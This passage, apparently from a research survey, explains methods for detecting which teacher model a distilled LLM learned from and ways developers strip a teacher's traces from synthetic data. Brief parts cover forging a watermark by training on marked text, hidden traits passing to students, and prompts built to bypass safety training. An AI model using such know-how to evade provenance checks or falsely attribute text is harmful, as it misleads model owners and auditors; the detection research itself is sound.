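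Including close relatives of the teacher in the list of candidates causes a different problem. With ten candidates, SCOUT identified R1 as the teacher of all seven models in another R1-trained group. When Jang and colleagues added the other six models in the group to the list, SCOUT identified R1 for only one of the seven. The method from *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs* (2026), which compares probabilities with those of an earlier version of the student, still identified R1 for six.

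A student can also show traces of several teachers. Dream-7B, whose training data included answers from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, became more similar to both. But Jang and colleagues already knew which two teachers to look for, and SCOUT normally identifies only one.

These limits matter for claims about commercial models. Ko and colleagues used ATLAS to compare models with GPT, Claude and Gemini. It correctly identified the teachers of six students whose teachers were known, attributing between 63.3% and 93.6% of each student's texts to the right family. Among models whose teachers are not publicly known, MiniMax-M2.7 most resembled Claude in 93.8% of its texts, Kimi K2.6 in 85.2% and GLM 5.2 in 84.7%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro most resembled GPT in 90.6%.

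The Claude results fit Anthropic's allegations against MiniMax, Moonshot and Zhipu, but they don't show how the models came to resemble Claude. The list of possible teachers had only three families, so a model whose real teacher was missing could still be assigned to one of them. ATLAS can report that none fits, and it did so for most texts from two models with no reported distillation from these families. That makes the strong matches more informative, but the models could still have picked up Claude's outputs from the web or learned from another model trained on them.

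When a company suspects that a particular customer trained a model on its teacher model's answers, *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference* (2026) proposes using the company's records of the prompts that the customer sent. An auditor gives those prompts to the teacher and the suspected student, then tests whether the student shows signs of having trained on the teacher's answers. This method doesn't require picking the teacher from a list of candidates, but only the teacher's owner has the records.

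## Identifying the teacher from a student's probabilities

A student's text contains only the tokens it generated, but its probabilities also show how likely the alternatives were. An auditor can run the student on text from a candidate teacher and record the probability the student assigns to each token. Anyone can do this with a model whose weights are public. Companies often withhold the probabilities of models they run themselves, so a closed model is much harder to test as a student. It can still be tested as a candidate teacher, because the auditor needs only its text.

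### Why a raw score misleads

The log-likelihood of a text is the sum of the logarithms of the probabilities that a model gives its tokens. It is the loss with the sign reversed, so a higher log-likelihood means that the text is easier for the model to predict. Choosing the candidate whose text has the highest average log-likelihood per token under the student can pick the wrong teacher, because some teachers' text is easy for every model to predict. In one sample, Llama 3.3 70B divided all 200 of its answers into numbered steps, with about seven headings per answer. After "Step 1" and "Step 2", any model can predict "Step 3", whether or not it trained on Llama's answers.

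In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues found that the obvious test rarely identified the right teacher. With four candidate teachers, it was right for two of Llama's seven students and none of the 12 students of two other teachers. Another version, which adjusted for how easily software could compress each text, was right for all of Llama's students and none of the others, the same result as naming Llama every time.

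Rawat and colleagues correct for this with a reference model, which is an earlier or related version of the student that ideally has not trained on any candidate's text. The score for candidate teacher $k$ is

$$s_k=\frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\Big[\ell_R\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big)-\ell_S\big(x_i,y_i^{(k)}\big)\Big],$$

where $y_i^{(k)}$ is the candidate's answer to prompt $x_i$, and $\ell_R$ and $\ell_S$ are the average losses per token of the reference model and the student. Text that is easy for every model lowers both losses, so the subtraction removes most of that effect. The table gives an example with invented numbers.

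| | Teacher A's text | Teacher B's text |
|---|---|---|
| Reference model's average loss | 0.65 | 1.50 |
| Student's average loss | 0.60 | 1.10 |
| Score | 0.05 | 0.40 |

The reference-based score identifies B as the teacher. The student gives each token of B's text a probability about $e^{0.40}\approx1.49$ times as high as the reference model does, compared with $e^{0.05}\approx1.05$ times for A's (both are geometric averages). A raw score would pick A instead, because the student gives A's text higher probabilities than B's. A's reference-based score can be above zero even if the student never trained on A's outputs, because training on one teacher's mathematics solutions makes other teachers' solutions slightly more predictable too.

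### Tests on students with known teachers

Rawat and colleagues fine-tuned four small Llama, Gemma and Qwen models on answers from three teachers: Qwen3 8B, Llama 3.3 70B and OpenAI's open-weight GPT-OSS-120B. They trained each model separately on each teacher's answers to two sets of about 1,000 questions, mostly mathematical. This produced 24 students, and they kept the 19 that had improved at mathematics. They tested each student on questions from the set it had not trained on, and included Gemma 3 27B, which had taught none of the students, as a fourth candidate teacher.

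The score identified the correct teacher for all 19 students. It did so again when the test prompts were programming tasks, so the auditor did not need to know which prompts the student had trained on.

The signal also appeared very early in training. The researchers saved a Qwen student after every parameter update, with 16 examples per update. The first update was too small to change the student. After the second, at 32 examples, the score already identified each of the three teachers correctly.

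They then tested seven models that other groups had distilled from DeepSeek-R1. Six came from DeepSeek, which had not published the prompts it used, and the seventh was s1.1-32B. The ten candidate teachers included R1, three Claude models, and OpenAI's o1 and o3. The score identified R1 as the teacher of all seven students with both sets of questions.

These were favourable conditions. Each student had one main teacher, distillation was the last stage of its training, and the researchers had the exact model the student started from. Commercial models often have several teachers and several more stages of training after distillation.

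### What weakens the signal

When Rawat and colleagues hid R1's reasoning traces and used only its final answers, accuracy on the seven real students fell from 100% to zero. Guessing would be right 10% of the time, so other candidates' text must have consistently scored higher. On one set of questions, removing the traces cut R1's average response by 94%, from about 3,578 words to 225. Companies often hide their models' reasoning or release only a summary, so outsiders can't run the full test. A teacher's owner could still run it with its own records of the traces.

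Unusual prompts during distillation also weakened the signal. When Llama 3.3 70B answered with a special mathematics template that greatly changed its writing, an auditor who did not know about the template identified the teacher of only two of four students. Showing each candidate teacher a few of the student's answers, so that it would write in a similar way, raised this to three.

The result also depends on the test prompts. Jang and colleagues tried the reference-based score on the same 12 descendants of R1's students that they had used to test SCOUT, their method based on part-of-speech templates. With mathematics questions, the score identified R1 for all 12. With one set of conversation prompts it identified R1 for none of them, and with another set it did so for four.

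A poorly chosen reference model can also ruin the comparison. If the reference in the invented example had already trained on B's answers, its loss on B's text might be 1.10 as well, and B's score would fall to zero. When Jang and colleagues used R1's original students as references for the 12 later models, the method identified R1 as the teacher of only three. A reference with too little training causes a different problem. Rawat and colleagues tested a Llama assistant taught by GPT-OSS. They identified the right teacher when they used either of two Llama assistants as the reference, but the wrong one when they used either of two Llama base models. With a base model as the reference, the difference in loss included everything the student had learned in becoming an assistant.

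Rawat and colleagues leave open what happens when one model writes the training data and another rewrites it. The score might point to the writer, the rewriter or neither.

### Naming a teacher and detecting distillation

In all these tests, the right teacher was among the candidates. But one candidate always scores highest, even if the student had no teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore use the margin between the two highest scores to decide whether distillation happened. A large margin suggests that the top candidate was the teacher, while a small one suggests that it was only slightly more similar to the student than the others were.

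The study tested each student with its teacher among the candidates and again with the teacher removed, using both sets of questions. This gave 76 cases for the 19 controlled students and 28 for the seven real ones. In half the cases, no candidate had taught the student, so always answering "distilled" would be right 50% of the time.

| How the researchers set the threshold | Cases tested | Correct |
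|---|---|---|
| Best single threshold for the controlled students | The same controlled students | 65 of 76 (85.5%) |
| The same threshold | Real students of R1 | 15 of 28 (53.6%) |
| Recalculated without the student being tested | Controlled students | 63 of 76 (82.9%) |
| Recalculated without the teacher being tested | Controlled students | 46 of 76 (60.5%) |
| Recalculated from the other six real students | Real students of R1 | 26 of 28 (92.9%) |

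A threshold on the margin worked well for new students of a familiar teacher but poorly for new teachers, because the size of the margin depends mostly on the teacher. Margins were large for GPT-OSS and Qwen3, which wrote out their reasoning. A stricter test, which required the results from both sets of questions to agree, detected all 12 of their students but only one of Llama's seven. Lowering the threshold enough to detect Llama's students causes false alarms elsewhere. When the researchers left GPT-OSS out of the calibration and then removed it from the candidates, the test wrongly attributed four of GPT-OSS's six students to another teacher.

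For the student s1.1-32B, R1 scored 0.105 higher than the next candidate teacher on one set of questions. That lead would have passed the threshold of 0.067 from the controlled students, but it fell short of the 0.176 threshold from R1's other students. With the higher threshold, the method ranked the correct teacher first but failed to detect distillation.

Jang and colleagues got weaker results when they ran this detection test on 19 students trained on mathematics. The test detected 11. When they removed the correct teacher from the candidates, it wrongly identified another model as the teacher for three students. That number rose to ten when they also left the correct teacher out of the calibration.

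### Calibrating the test for one teacher

An auditor who suspects a particular teacher can train comparison models, called shadow models, instead of relying on a general threshold. Chen and Du (2026), in *A Preliminary Study of LLM Distillation Inference*, trained 50 copies of a small Llama model on reasoning by Qwen 2.5 7B and another 50 on reference answers to the same questions. They then measured how well each copy predicted Qwen's reasoning on 500 questions. The suspected student counts as distilled if its results are more like the first group's.

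On a single question, a randomly chosen distilled model scored higher than a randomly chosen independent one only about 67% of the time. Combining all 500 questions separated the two groups perfectly. For two bell-shaped distributions, 67% means the averages are about 0.63 standard deviations apart. If the questions were independent, combining 500 of them would increase this gap to $0.63\times\sqrt{500}\approx14$ standard deviations, enough to keep the groups from overlapping.

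The test produces a p-value, the probability that a model trained independently would match the teacher at least this closely. With $M$ independent shadow models, the p-value cannot go below $1/(M+1)$, so 50 shadow models give a minimum of about 0.02. That may be too high for a public accusation, because a company that tested 50 innocent models at this level could expect to accuse about one of them.

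Paraphrasing the teacher's reasoning before training weakened the signal, but the test still detected every distilled student at a significance level of about 5%. A more serious limitation is that the independent models learned only from reference answers. Students of another reasoning model might also have become better at predicting Qwen's reasoning, but the experiment did not include any. The auditor also has to know some of the student's training prompts, normally from the teacher's account logs, and to train the shadow models in the same way as the student.

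### Unusual characters from o1

Rawat and colleagues noticed another clue in the answers of OpenAI's reasoning model o1, which often used characters outside ASCII, the basic set of 128 letters, digits and symbols. They prepared two versions of each answer, the original and one that replaced each non-ASCII character with a code, such as "\u2022" for a bullet. They calculated the reference-based score for both versions. A student that has learned o1's use of these characters should score higher on the original.

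Four models that the researchers trained on o1's answers had gaps of 0.057 to 0.073 between the two scores. Nine Llama and Gemma models that they did not expect to have learned from o1 had gaps of −0.073 to 0.037. The two ranges did not overlap, but the test used only 100 questions from one set. The researchers regard the gap as a cue that needs other evidence to support it.

The gaps were much larger in models whose teachers are unknown. DeepSeek-R1's was 0.937, about 13 times the largest gap in a known student of o1. Such a large difference is hard to interpret, partly because the reference models were less suitable. GPT-OSS-120B had a gap of 0.831 against GPT-2 XL, a much older OpenAI model, and 0.321 against the smaller GPT-OSS-20B. The older reference may have inflated the first gap, or GPT-OSS-20B may have learned the same characters, which would reduce the second.

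### QwQ-32B, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues applied both tests to GPT-OSS and DeepSeek-R1, and the reference-based score to Alibaba's QwQ-32B. The clearest result was for QwQ-32B. Its reference was QwQ-32B-Preview, which Alibaba released in November 2024. R1 came out in January 2025 and QwQ-32B in March. R1 had the highest score on both sets of questions, well ahead of the next candidate, so Alibaba may have trained QwQ-32B on R1's outputs after releasing the preview.

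For R1, the researchers used DeepSeek-MoE-16B as the reference, and o1 and QwQ-32B-Preview ranked near the top of the candidate teachers. Together with the character test, this suggests that R1 may have learned from o1, directly or through another model. It does not show that DeepSeek collected o1's answers deliberately, since they could also have entered R1's training data through text scraped from the web. One of the paper's authors works at OpenAI, which helped fund the research and accuses DeepSeek of distilling its models.

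The GPT-OSS results are the least certain, because OpenAI has not released a suitable earlier version to compare it with. With GPT-2 XL as the reference, R1 and QwQ-32B-Preview had the highest scores. Both may have learned from o1, so GPT-OSS could resemble them if OpenAI also trained it on o1's outputs. o1 itself scored low, but its hidden reasoning would lower its score even if it had been the teacher.

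The researchers call these results preliminary and say they cannot support definite conclusions. Their method assumes that the student had only one teacher in the final stage of training, and the candidate teachers may have been trained on one another's outputs.

### What each method requires

Other methods require different access to the student or teacher. The table compares them with those already described.

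| Method | Needed from the student | Needed from the teacher or its owner | Main tests so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Part-of-speech templates | Text | Text from every candidate | Small and medium language models |
| Reference-based score | Probabilities, plus those of a suitable earlier version | Text, preferably with reasoning | 19 controlled and seven real students |
| Shadow models | Probabilities or next-token predictions | Text and records of the student's prompts | Mainly one teacher and one base model |
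| Detection from open weights | The full weights | Outputs for chosen inputs | Image models |
| Expert routing | Text, or the weights for a direct reading | Text | Nine pairs of students with one teacher |
| Watermark | Next-token predictions in the test below | A secret key, and a mark placed in the text beforehand | Fine-tuned language models |

*Knowledge Distillation Detection for Open-weights Models* (Shi, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) presents a method for auditors who have the student's weights but none of its training data. For image classifiers, the researchers used the weights to create artificial pictures that the student classifies confidently, then compared the student's outputs with each candidate teacher's. For image generators, they used an empty prompt. The method beat earlier ones on both kinds of model, but they did not test it on language models.

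Each layer of a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-R1 contains many small networks, called experts, and a router that sends each token to only a few of them. R1 uses eight of 256, plus one that is always active. In *Leave It to the Experts*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2025) measured how often each expert was active on different subjects, and how often two experts were active together. They then compared these routing patterns between models. Because the numbering of experts is arbitrary, they matched up the experts in whatever order made the patterns most similar.

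An auditor who can't see a model's router trains a proxy, another mixture-of-experts model that imitates the first model's text, and measures the proxy's routing instead. Li and colleagues did this for R1 with 280 prompts. For each of nine datasets, they also trained two copies of a small model, one with R1's answers and one without, and tested whether they could tell from the routing patterns which copy was R1's student.

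The 94% accuracy they report is an average over four subject areas of unequal size. The routing method was right for eight of the nine pairs, only one more than a classifier based on writing style, which had a reported accuracy of 88%. When they also trained proxies for the students, the routing method got all nine right.

The proxy learned only from R1's text, so its routing cannot contain information about R1's router that is missing from that text. Comparing the proxy's routing may be another way of measuring style. The test was also easier than a real investigation because exactly one model in each pair was a student of R1. It does not show how often the method would wrongly identify an unrelated model as a student.

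### Watermarks that students inherit

A teacher's owner can prepare for detection by putting a watermark in the text, a statistical pattern that readers don't notice but that the owner can find with a secret key. In a common method, the key and the last few tokens determine a number $R_v$ between 0 and 1 for every possible next token $v$. The numbers look random to anyone without the key. The model then picks the token with the highest value of

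$$R_v^{1/p_v},$$

where $p_v$ is the token's ordinary probability. Suppose "large" has a probability of 0.6 and "big" has 0.4, and the key gives them 0.5 and 0.7. The values are $0.5^{1/0.6}\approx0.31$ and $0.7^{1/0.4}\approx0.41$, so the model writes "big". Across many contexts it still writes "large" 60% of the time, but the tokens it picks tend to have high values of $R$. To check a text, the owner adds up $-\ln(1-R)$ for its tokens. This averages 1 per token in unmarked text and more in marked text.

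A student trained on marked text learns some of these choices, so after the same few tokens it becomes slightly more likely to predict the token that the key favoured. *Watermarking Makes Language Models Radioactive* (2024) calls this effect radioactivity. It found that fine-tuning on marked text left traces that the teacher's owner could detect with high confidence, while training on unmarked text was hard to detect in realistic conditions. According to *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025), research on this effect reported p-values below $10^{-30}$ even when the test prompts differed from the training data.

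*TextSeal* (Sander, Chang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether watermarks also pass through reasoning traces. The teacher, a 14-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, wrote solutions to 5,000 mathematics problems with each of three watermarks and once without any. After filtering out poor solutions, the researchers trained a small Qwen model on each set. They then gave each student the traces it had trained on, recorded its most likely next token at every position and checked whether the watermark key favoured those tokens. They counted each combination of context and predicted token only once.

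All three watermarks passed to the students. For the researchers' own watermark, the p-value was about $10^{-84}$, or $10^{-110}$ when they gave more weight to positions where several tokens were plausible. Because they scored 1.4 to 2.2 million predictions for each student, even a weak preference, averaging only 1% to 2% above chance, would be enough to produce the first figure. The watermarks did not make the traces less useful for training. Students trained on watermarked traces improved from 64.5% to between 75.2% and 79.9% on a set of school mathematics problems, compared with 75.5% for the student of the unmarked teacher.

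This test needs the student's predictions and the text it trained on, so an owner would have to keep records of what it sent to a suspected customer. Two newer methods change how the mark reaches the student. Xu and Robey (2026), in *Antidistillation Fingerprinting*, use a proxy for the student to choose the tokens that should make the mark easiest to detect after training. Their mark was easier to detect than earlier ones and reduced quality less, even when they did not know the student's architecture. *Radioactive Feedback* (2026) puts the mark in the scores a model gives as a grader, so it can pass to a student that never sees the grader's text. This mark affects the form of the student's answers and how the student approaches problems.

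Later training can weaken an inherited watermark. In *Radioactive Feedback*, the watermark was still detectable after further training, though deliberate attempts to remove it weakened it more. Rawat and colleagues cite *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* as finding that developers can often weaken or remove watermarks in later training. A student without a watermark may therefore still have trained on the teacher's text.

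A mark in a student does not prove deliberate distillation either, since marked text can reach training data through the web. *On the Learnability of Watermarks* (2023) also points out that someone could train a student on watermarked samples so that it writes text that falsely appears to come from the watermark's owner. A third model trained on that text might then inherit the mark without being trained on any output from the owner's model.

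Watermarks are now widely used for other reasons. Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) says the company adopted a version of Google DeepMind's SynthID-Text to comply with EU rules on marking AI-generated content. Anthropic lists current models such as Claude Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5 among those with the watermark. In Sander and colleagues' experiment, a SynthID watermark passed to the student, so Claude's might too. Anthropic presents its watermark as a way to recognise text that Claude helped write and doesn't mention detecting students. The watermark is sparse in code and factual text, where few alternative tokens would be correct, so a student trained mainly on Claude's code would probably inherit less of it.

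## Removing a teacher's traces from synthetic data

Developers usually clean synthetic data, or text written by a model, before training on it. Some of a teacher's traces are much easier to remove than others. A search can find a name, but a false date looks just like a true one, and a hidden preference may not be visible in the text. Developers therefore tend to remove names first, then deal with refusals, stock phrases and false answers. They may also rewrite the text with another model, add text from other teachers, and finish with training meant to correct whatever is left.

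### Names and makers

The Allen Institute for AI publishes its training data and filters, so its models are a good example of current practice. Many of the reasoning traces used to train its OLMo 3 Think models came from two Chinese models, Alibaba's QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1. According to *Olmo 3*, the institute removed examples that mentioned other developers or a model's knowledge cutoff. It also removed highly repetitive text, answers in which at least 5% of the characters were Chinese, and reasoning that reflected Chinese political values. Each filtering phase removed no more than about 1% of most collections.

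Before training the 32-billion-parameter version, the team filtered the data again to remove references to other models' identities and irrelevant prompts, such as requests to generate a photo. This removed 0.6% of the examples, reducing the total from 2,268,468 to 2,253,916, which suggests the first pass had missed some of these.

A search for names can miss an answer that describes the maker without naming it, or that gives the name in another script. It can also delete a useful answer about the history of OpenAI. Even a perfect search would not teach the student its own name. The student can still use the name of an assistant that appeared in its pretraining data. An OLMo 3 base model became far more likely to call itself Claude after training on Claude's answers with every name removed. In the August 2026 survey of 190 models, OLMo's Instruct versions still gave wrong names, nearly always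 ChatGPT. The institute acknowledges that preserving a heavily distilled model's identity takes "a meaningful amount of data work and system prompt design".

### Refusals and stock phrases

Deleting every refusal leaves a student with no examples of how to turn down a harmful request. *Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) tested removing only the stock refusal sentence and keeping the explanation. For example, "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that. Counterfeiting money is illegal" would become "Counterfeiting money is illegal."

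They fine-tuned base models on 1,024 Alpaca examples and 256 answers to harmful requests, and changed only the form of those 256 answers. They then tested the models on harmful requests and on harmless ones that sound dangerous, such as how to blow up a balloon. The table shows the results for Llama 3.1 8B, with two test sets of each kind.

| Form of the 256 answers | Harmless requests answered | Harmful requests answered |
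|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then reason | 39%, 41% | 2%, 2% |
| Reason, then stock refusal | 60%, 54% | 2%, 4% |
| Stock refusal only | 48%, 44% | 3%, 2% |
| Reason only | 71%, 60% | 2%, 6% |

Kim and Kim think the stock sentence teaches a model to react to surface cues such as "blow up", whereas an explanation has to address what the person is asking for. In a further test, the model answered 80% of the harmless requests when the explanations named the dangerous act, compared with 72% when they referred vaguely to "this type of query".

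The method may make models slightly less safe. Kim and Kim describe safety as comparable, but on one set of harmful prompts the rate of unsafe answers rose from 2% to 6% for Llama and from 0% to 6% for a Mistral model. On four sets of prompts designed to get around safety training, the averages hardly changed. Another model, Llama 3.3 70B, edited the answers, so some of its wording may have replaced the teacher's.

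Deleting every answer that contains a stock phrase is less practical, because a teacher's style runs through nearly all its text. Even if a filter makes a phrase rare in the training data, the student may still use it often. For example, many language models tend to write stories about a lighthouse keeper called Elias. Hamilton and Mimno (2026) found in *Elias in the Lighthouse, Again?* that only about 3,053 of the 78,958 stories in OLMo 3's post-training data contained any of 11 unusual words typical of such stories, but these stories had a disproportionate influence on what the model wrote.

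### Checking facts

Suppose a teacher model writes 100,000 answers, of which 5% are false. A checker catches 80% of the false answers and wrongly discards 3% of the true ones. This leaves 93,150 answers, of which 1,000, or about 1.1%, are false. If the checker makes many of the same errors as the teacher, it may catch only 20% of the false answers.

| | Before checking | Independent checker | Checker with the teacher's beliefs |
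|---|---|---|---|
| False answers left | 5,000 | 1,000 | 4,000 |
| True answers left | 95,000 | 92,150 | 92,150 |
| Share false | 5.0% | 1.1% | 4.2% |

The second checker also leaves the worst kind of error, since the false answers it accepts are mostly systematic errors that both models share.

Asking the same checker several times helps only if its mistakes are random. Suppose it checks each answer five times, and only answers that pass every check are kept. If each check had an independent 20% chance of catching a false answer, the five together would catch $1-0.8^5=67\%$ of them. They would also discard 14% of the true answers, and 2.0% of the remaining answers would be false. But if the checker accepts false answers because of a systematic error, all five checks will usually agree, and the share of false answers will stay near 4.2%.

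*Self-Verified Distillation* (Lee and Liang, 2026) used unanimous votes in an extreme case, where one model was the teacher, the checker and the student. A 4-billion-parameter Qwen model wrote eight solutions to each problem, then checked each solution in three ways. It first guessed the question from the solution alone and compared its guess with the real question. It then looked for factual and logical errors, and finally judged whether the whole solution was correct. Each check ran five times, and a solution had to pass every time.

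The second check uses a lenient prompt: "When unsure, lean toward accepting statements unless they contain clear errors." The third uses a strict one, under which the model must work out its own solution and reject anything less than 95% correct. This combination makes sense in mathematics, where a checker can redo the work. It would be less suitable for facts that can't be worked out, such as the date of an obscure village church. If the checker doesn't know the date, a lenient prompt would let a wrong one through, and a strict prompt would probably delete many correct ones.

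The checks helped with mathematics. On the 2026 AIME, the model scored 59.3% before training, 62.3% after training on unchecked solutions, 64.7% with a simple correctness check and 69.3% with all three checks. On programming problems, training on unchecked solutions made the model worse. But the model may make the same mistake five times out of five, and Lee and Liang warn that the method can reinforce systematic errors.

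Fact-checking can't stop a student model from learning to guess, because it can also learn to guess from true statements that are unfamiliar to it. To prevent this, a developer would have to test what the student knows and remove unfamiliar claims, even true ones, as Becker and colleagues did for their biographies.

### Rewriting by another model

Rewriting can change features that a search would miss, such as sentence patterns and word order. More drastic rewriting removes more of the teacher's style. Sun and colleagues could still identify the writer of most paraphrased chat answers, but Armstrong usually could not after a model had rewritten business texts to resemble company filings. Paraphrasing usually preserves a text's claims, including false ones.

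The rewriting model adds its own traces. If Gemini rewrites Claude's answers, the student trains on Gemini's wording. The August 2026 experiment on imitation suggests that this could affect which model the student claims to be, as well as its style, since students tended to name the model that wrote their training text, even when that model was imitating another. A thorough rewrite may therefore only replace one wrong name with another. Too much of the teacher may remain if the rewrite is light, and even after a "caveman" rewrite of Claude's answers, one student still claimed to be Claude much more often than before.

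Rewriting can also introduce errors into answers that have already been fact-checked. If the rewriting model introduced an error into 1% of the true answers among the 93,150 left after the independent check, it would add about 920 false answers and raise the share of false answers from 1.1% to 2.1%. A developer who plans to rewrite and fact-check should check the facts after rewriting, or both before and after.

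Reasoning traces are especially easy to damage. Li, Cao and colleagues found that a student model learned somewhat less from traces without "wait" and similar words, and nothing useful from traces whose steps were shuffled. Rewriting a trace into smooth prose could do similar harm if it removes false starts and corrections that the student needs in its training data.

One way to limit traces of other models is to have a model from the student's own base family rewrite the data. The new text would then contain habits the student already has. It would also be more familiar to the student, and familiarity seemed to reduce made-up information in Lewis and colleagues' test with a television manual. However, a small model may introduce more errors than a strong one.

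### Mixing teachers

Mixing data from two teachers dilutes habits that belong to only one of them but leaves the habits they share. If one teacher begins 30% of its answers with "Certainly" and the other never does, a student trained equally on both should begin about 15% of its answers that way. Mixing may also teach the student to call itself by several wrong names instead of one.

A second teacher can help more with facts if the developer keeps only the answers both teachers agree on. Suppose each teacher is right on 80% of a set of four-option questions. If their errors are unrelated, both are right on 64% of the questions and give the same wrong answer on 1.3%, so only 2.0% of the agreed answers are false. Now suppose both teachers tend to err on the same hard questions, which have tempting wrong options. In the earlier example, both were right on 73.3% of the questions and gave the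 same wrong answer on 7.9%, so about 9.7% of the agreed answers would be false, nearly five times the share with unrelated errors. Agreement between two commercial models is useful evidence, but much weaker than it would be if they had learned independently.

For part of the preference data used to train its Instruct model, the OLMo 3 team collected answers from about 20 models by OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Mistral, Alibaba and others. For each prompt, GPT-4.1 judged four answers, and the team kept the best and the worst as a pair. OpenAI still influences this data despite the variety of teachers, because its model chose the winner every time. If GPT-4.1 prefers a certain style, the student will move towards that style, whichever company's model wrote the answers.

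### Training against overused phrases

Developers can also remove a habit from the student after distillation. *Antislop* (2025) describes two connected tools for this. The first is a sampler, which chooses each token as the model writes. When the sampler detects a banned phrase, it goes back to the phrase's first token, multiplies that token's probability by $10^{-10s}$ and chooses again. The developer sets the strength $s$ between 0 and 1. At $s=0.2$, the probability falls by a factor of 100, which usually removes "tapestry" from a story but still allows it in an essay about weaving, where hardly any other word fits.

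The sampler removed every banned phrase in tests with Gemma 3 12B, but it reduced the number of tokens the system could write per second by 69% to 96%, depending on the length of the list. The second tool makes the change permanent. Each time the sampler goes back, it saves the text so far, the rejected token (such as "Elara") and several acceptable replacements (such as "Nadia" and "Freya"). The model then trains on these records. For a rejected token $r$ and a replacement $c$, with scores $y_r$ and $y_c$, the main part of the loss is a weighted average of

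$$\log\!\big(1+e^{\,m-(y_c-y_r)}\big).$$

One term in the training loss pushes the replacement token's score above the rejected token's. Once the lead reaches the margin $m$, that term's weight falls to zero. Two other terms keep the scores close to their original values, most tightly for tokens that are neither replacements nor rejected.

Samuel Paech and colleagues, who built the tools, compared this method with direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common form of preference training, on the same records.

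| Gemma 3 12B | Banned phrases removed | Writing quality | Variety of words |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 67.8 | 100 |
| Antislop, 2,000 phrases | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
| Antislop, 8,000 phrases | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO, 2,000 phrases | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO, 8,000 phrases | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

DPO keeps widening the gap between the preferred and rejected tokens even after the model has learned to avoid the phrase, and the researchers think this is why the model's writing gets worse. Their own method worked less well on Llama 3.3 70B, which tended to repeat itself after such training. They had to limit the training to the output layer, and the method removed only 66% of the banned phrases. GPT-5 graded the writing quality, so those scores reflect another model's preferences.

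Banning some words or names can also lead a model to overuse others. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026) collected 44,782 stories from 20 models for *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction*. On average, two randomly chosen characters from the same model's stories had a 7.3% chance of sharing a name. The researchers then told each model not to use its 20 most common names. The chance of a match on those names fell from 7.0% to 0.2%, but the chance of a match on other names rose to 1.4%. Gemma began to overuse the name Hemlock, and a version of Gemma already trained with Antislop did the same with Fitzwilliam.

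The total fell by more than three-quarters, so the researchers' claim that bans merely displace the problem is too pessimistic. But the new names were often strange. In the English stories, the share of names that appeared in American records of real first names fell from 52.2% to 20.2%.

One method for reducing repeated names in generated stories works without access to the model's probabilities. The model writes a story with placeholders and proposes five sets of names, and a program counts the names used so far and avoids any that make up 2% or more of them. This cut the chance of a shared name to 0.4%, and 43.7% of English names were in the records. Most of the gain came from asking for several sets, which cut the chance of a shared name by 89% even without the count. The method uses 3.3 times as many tokens as ordinary writing, but a developer would need to run it only once, when making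 the training data. Asking the models to avoid clichéd names did not help.

Removing a model's habitual phrases in one language may leave those in another unchanged. The Antislop version of Gemma repeated its most common English story openings about half as often as the original did, but its most common Spanish opening stayed the same.

### Identity training and system prompts

Developers give a student its own name by adding training examples in which it answers questions about itself. Tülu 3, an earlier assistant that the Allen Institute built on Meta's Llama 3.1, had 240 of these (24 prompts, each repeated ten times) among about 940,000 examples. Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) found in *Chunky Post-Training* that these examples also led Tülu 3 to tell users that the institute had made other companies' models. The examples taught it to answer questions about a model's maker with "the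 Allen Institute", but not that the answer depends on which model the question is about.

Corrective data can easily teach a model the wrong rule. Murray and colleagues report that Claude Haiku 4.5, when asked "Is 5+8=13?", replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Nobody outside Anthropic can trace the cause, but examples in which a model corrects users' mistakes could teach it to object to a certain form of question. In Tülu 3, whose data is public, the researchers found that such associations often persisted after reinforcement learning.

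OLMo 3 Think's fine-tuning data included 290 identity prompts, about one in every 7,800 examples. In the preference data, the team removed other models' identities from the preferred answers but deliberately left the rejected answers unfiltered, reasoning that a bad answer provides a useful contrast. If a rejected answer says "I am Qwen", training makes the student less likely to say so. But rejecting one wrong name can make another more common, as may have happened when Kimi K3 learned to deny being ChatGPT.

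Adding a line to the system prompt is easier and can work immediately, which may be how K3 stopped calling itself Claude within three days. But the line has no effect when someone downloads the model and runs it without the prompt. Neither the prompt nor training on a few hundred identity answers necessarily changes how the student writes, what it refuses or which false claims it repeats.

Traces of earlier training can also survive extensive later training. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) compared a small OLMo 2 model trained on certain documents with a control that was not. Both then went through the same full post-training, including supervised fine-tuning, preference training and reinforcement learning. Afterwards, 89% of the difference in the probabilities they gave those documents remained. The study tested single documents rather than a teacher's answers, but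 it shows that ordinary post-training may erase little. In Tang and Yen's experiment, safety training also failed to remove the difference between students of cautious and reckless teachers.

### Hidden traits

A developer trying to remove a hidden trait has no word or claim to search for, so the table compares four general precautions. The number lists come from experiments in which teacher models passed on a liking for owls or cats, and the ordinary answers are the science solutions through which teachers passed on a cautious or reckless leaning.

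| Precaution | Number lists | Ordinary answers |
|---|---|---|
| Paraphrase | Stopped the transfer | The leaning still passed on |
| Mixed teachers | Should weaken the transfer | Should weaken leanings the teachers do not share |
| Leaving divergence tokens out of the loss | Removed most of the transfer | Narrowed the gap between students by 29% and 60% |
| Teacher with a different base model | Usually stopped the transfer | The leaning still passed on |

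Ordinary prose is harder to clean because a teacher's leanings can affect which considerations its text includes and how much weight each gets, and paraphrasing preserves much of that.

Mixing teachers is the least certain of the four, because the entries in the table are predictions. If two teachers lean in opposite directions, their effects could partly cancel. But adding a neutral teacher's text to a dataset leaves all of the first teacher's examples in place, so a student may still learn the trait from them. Replacing half of those examples with the neutral text should work better than adding to them.

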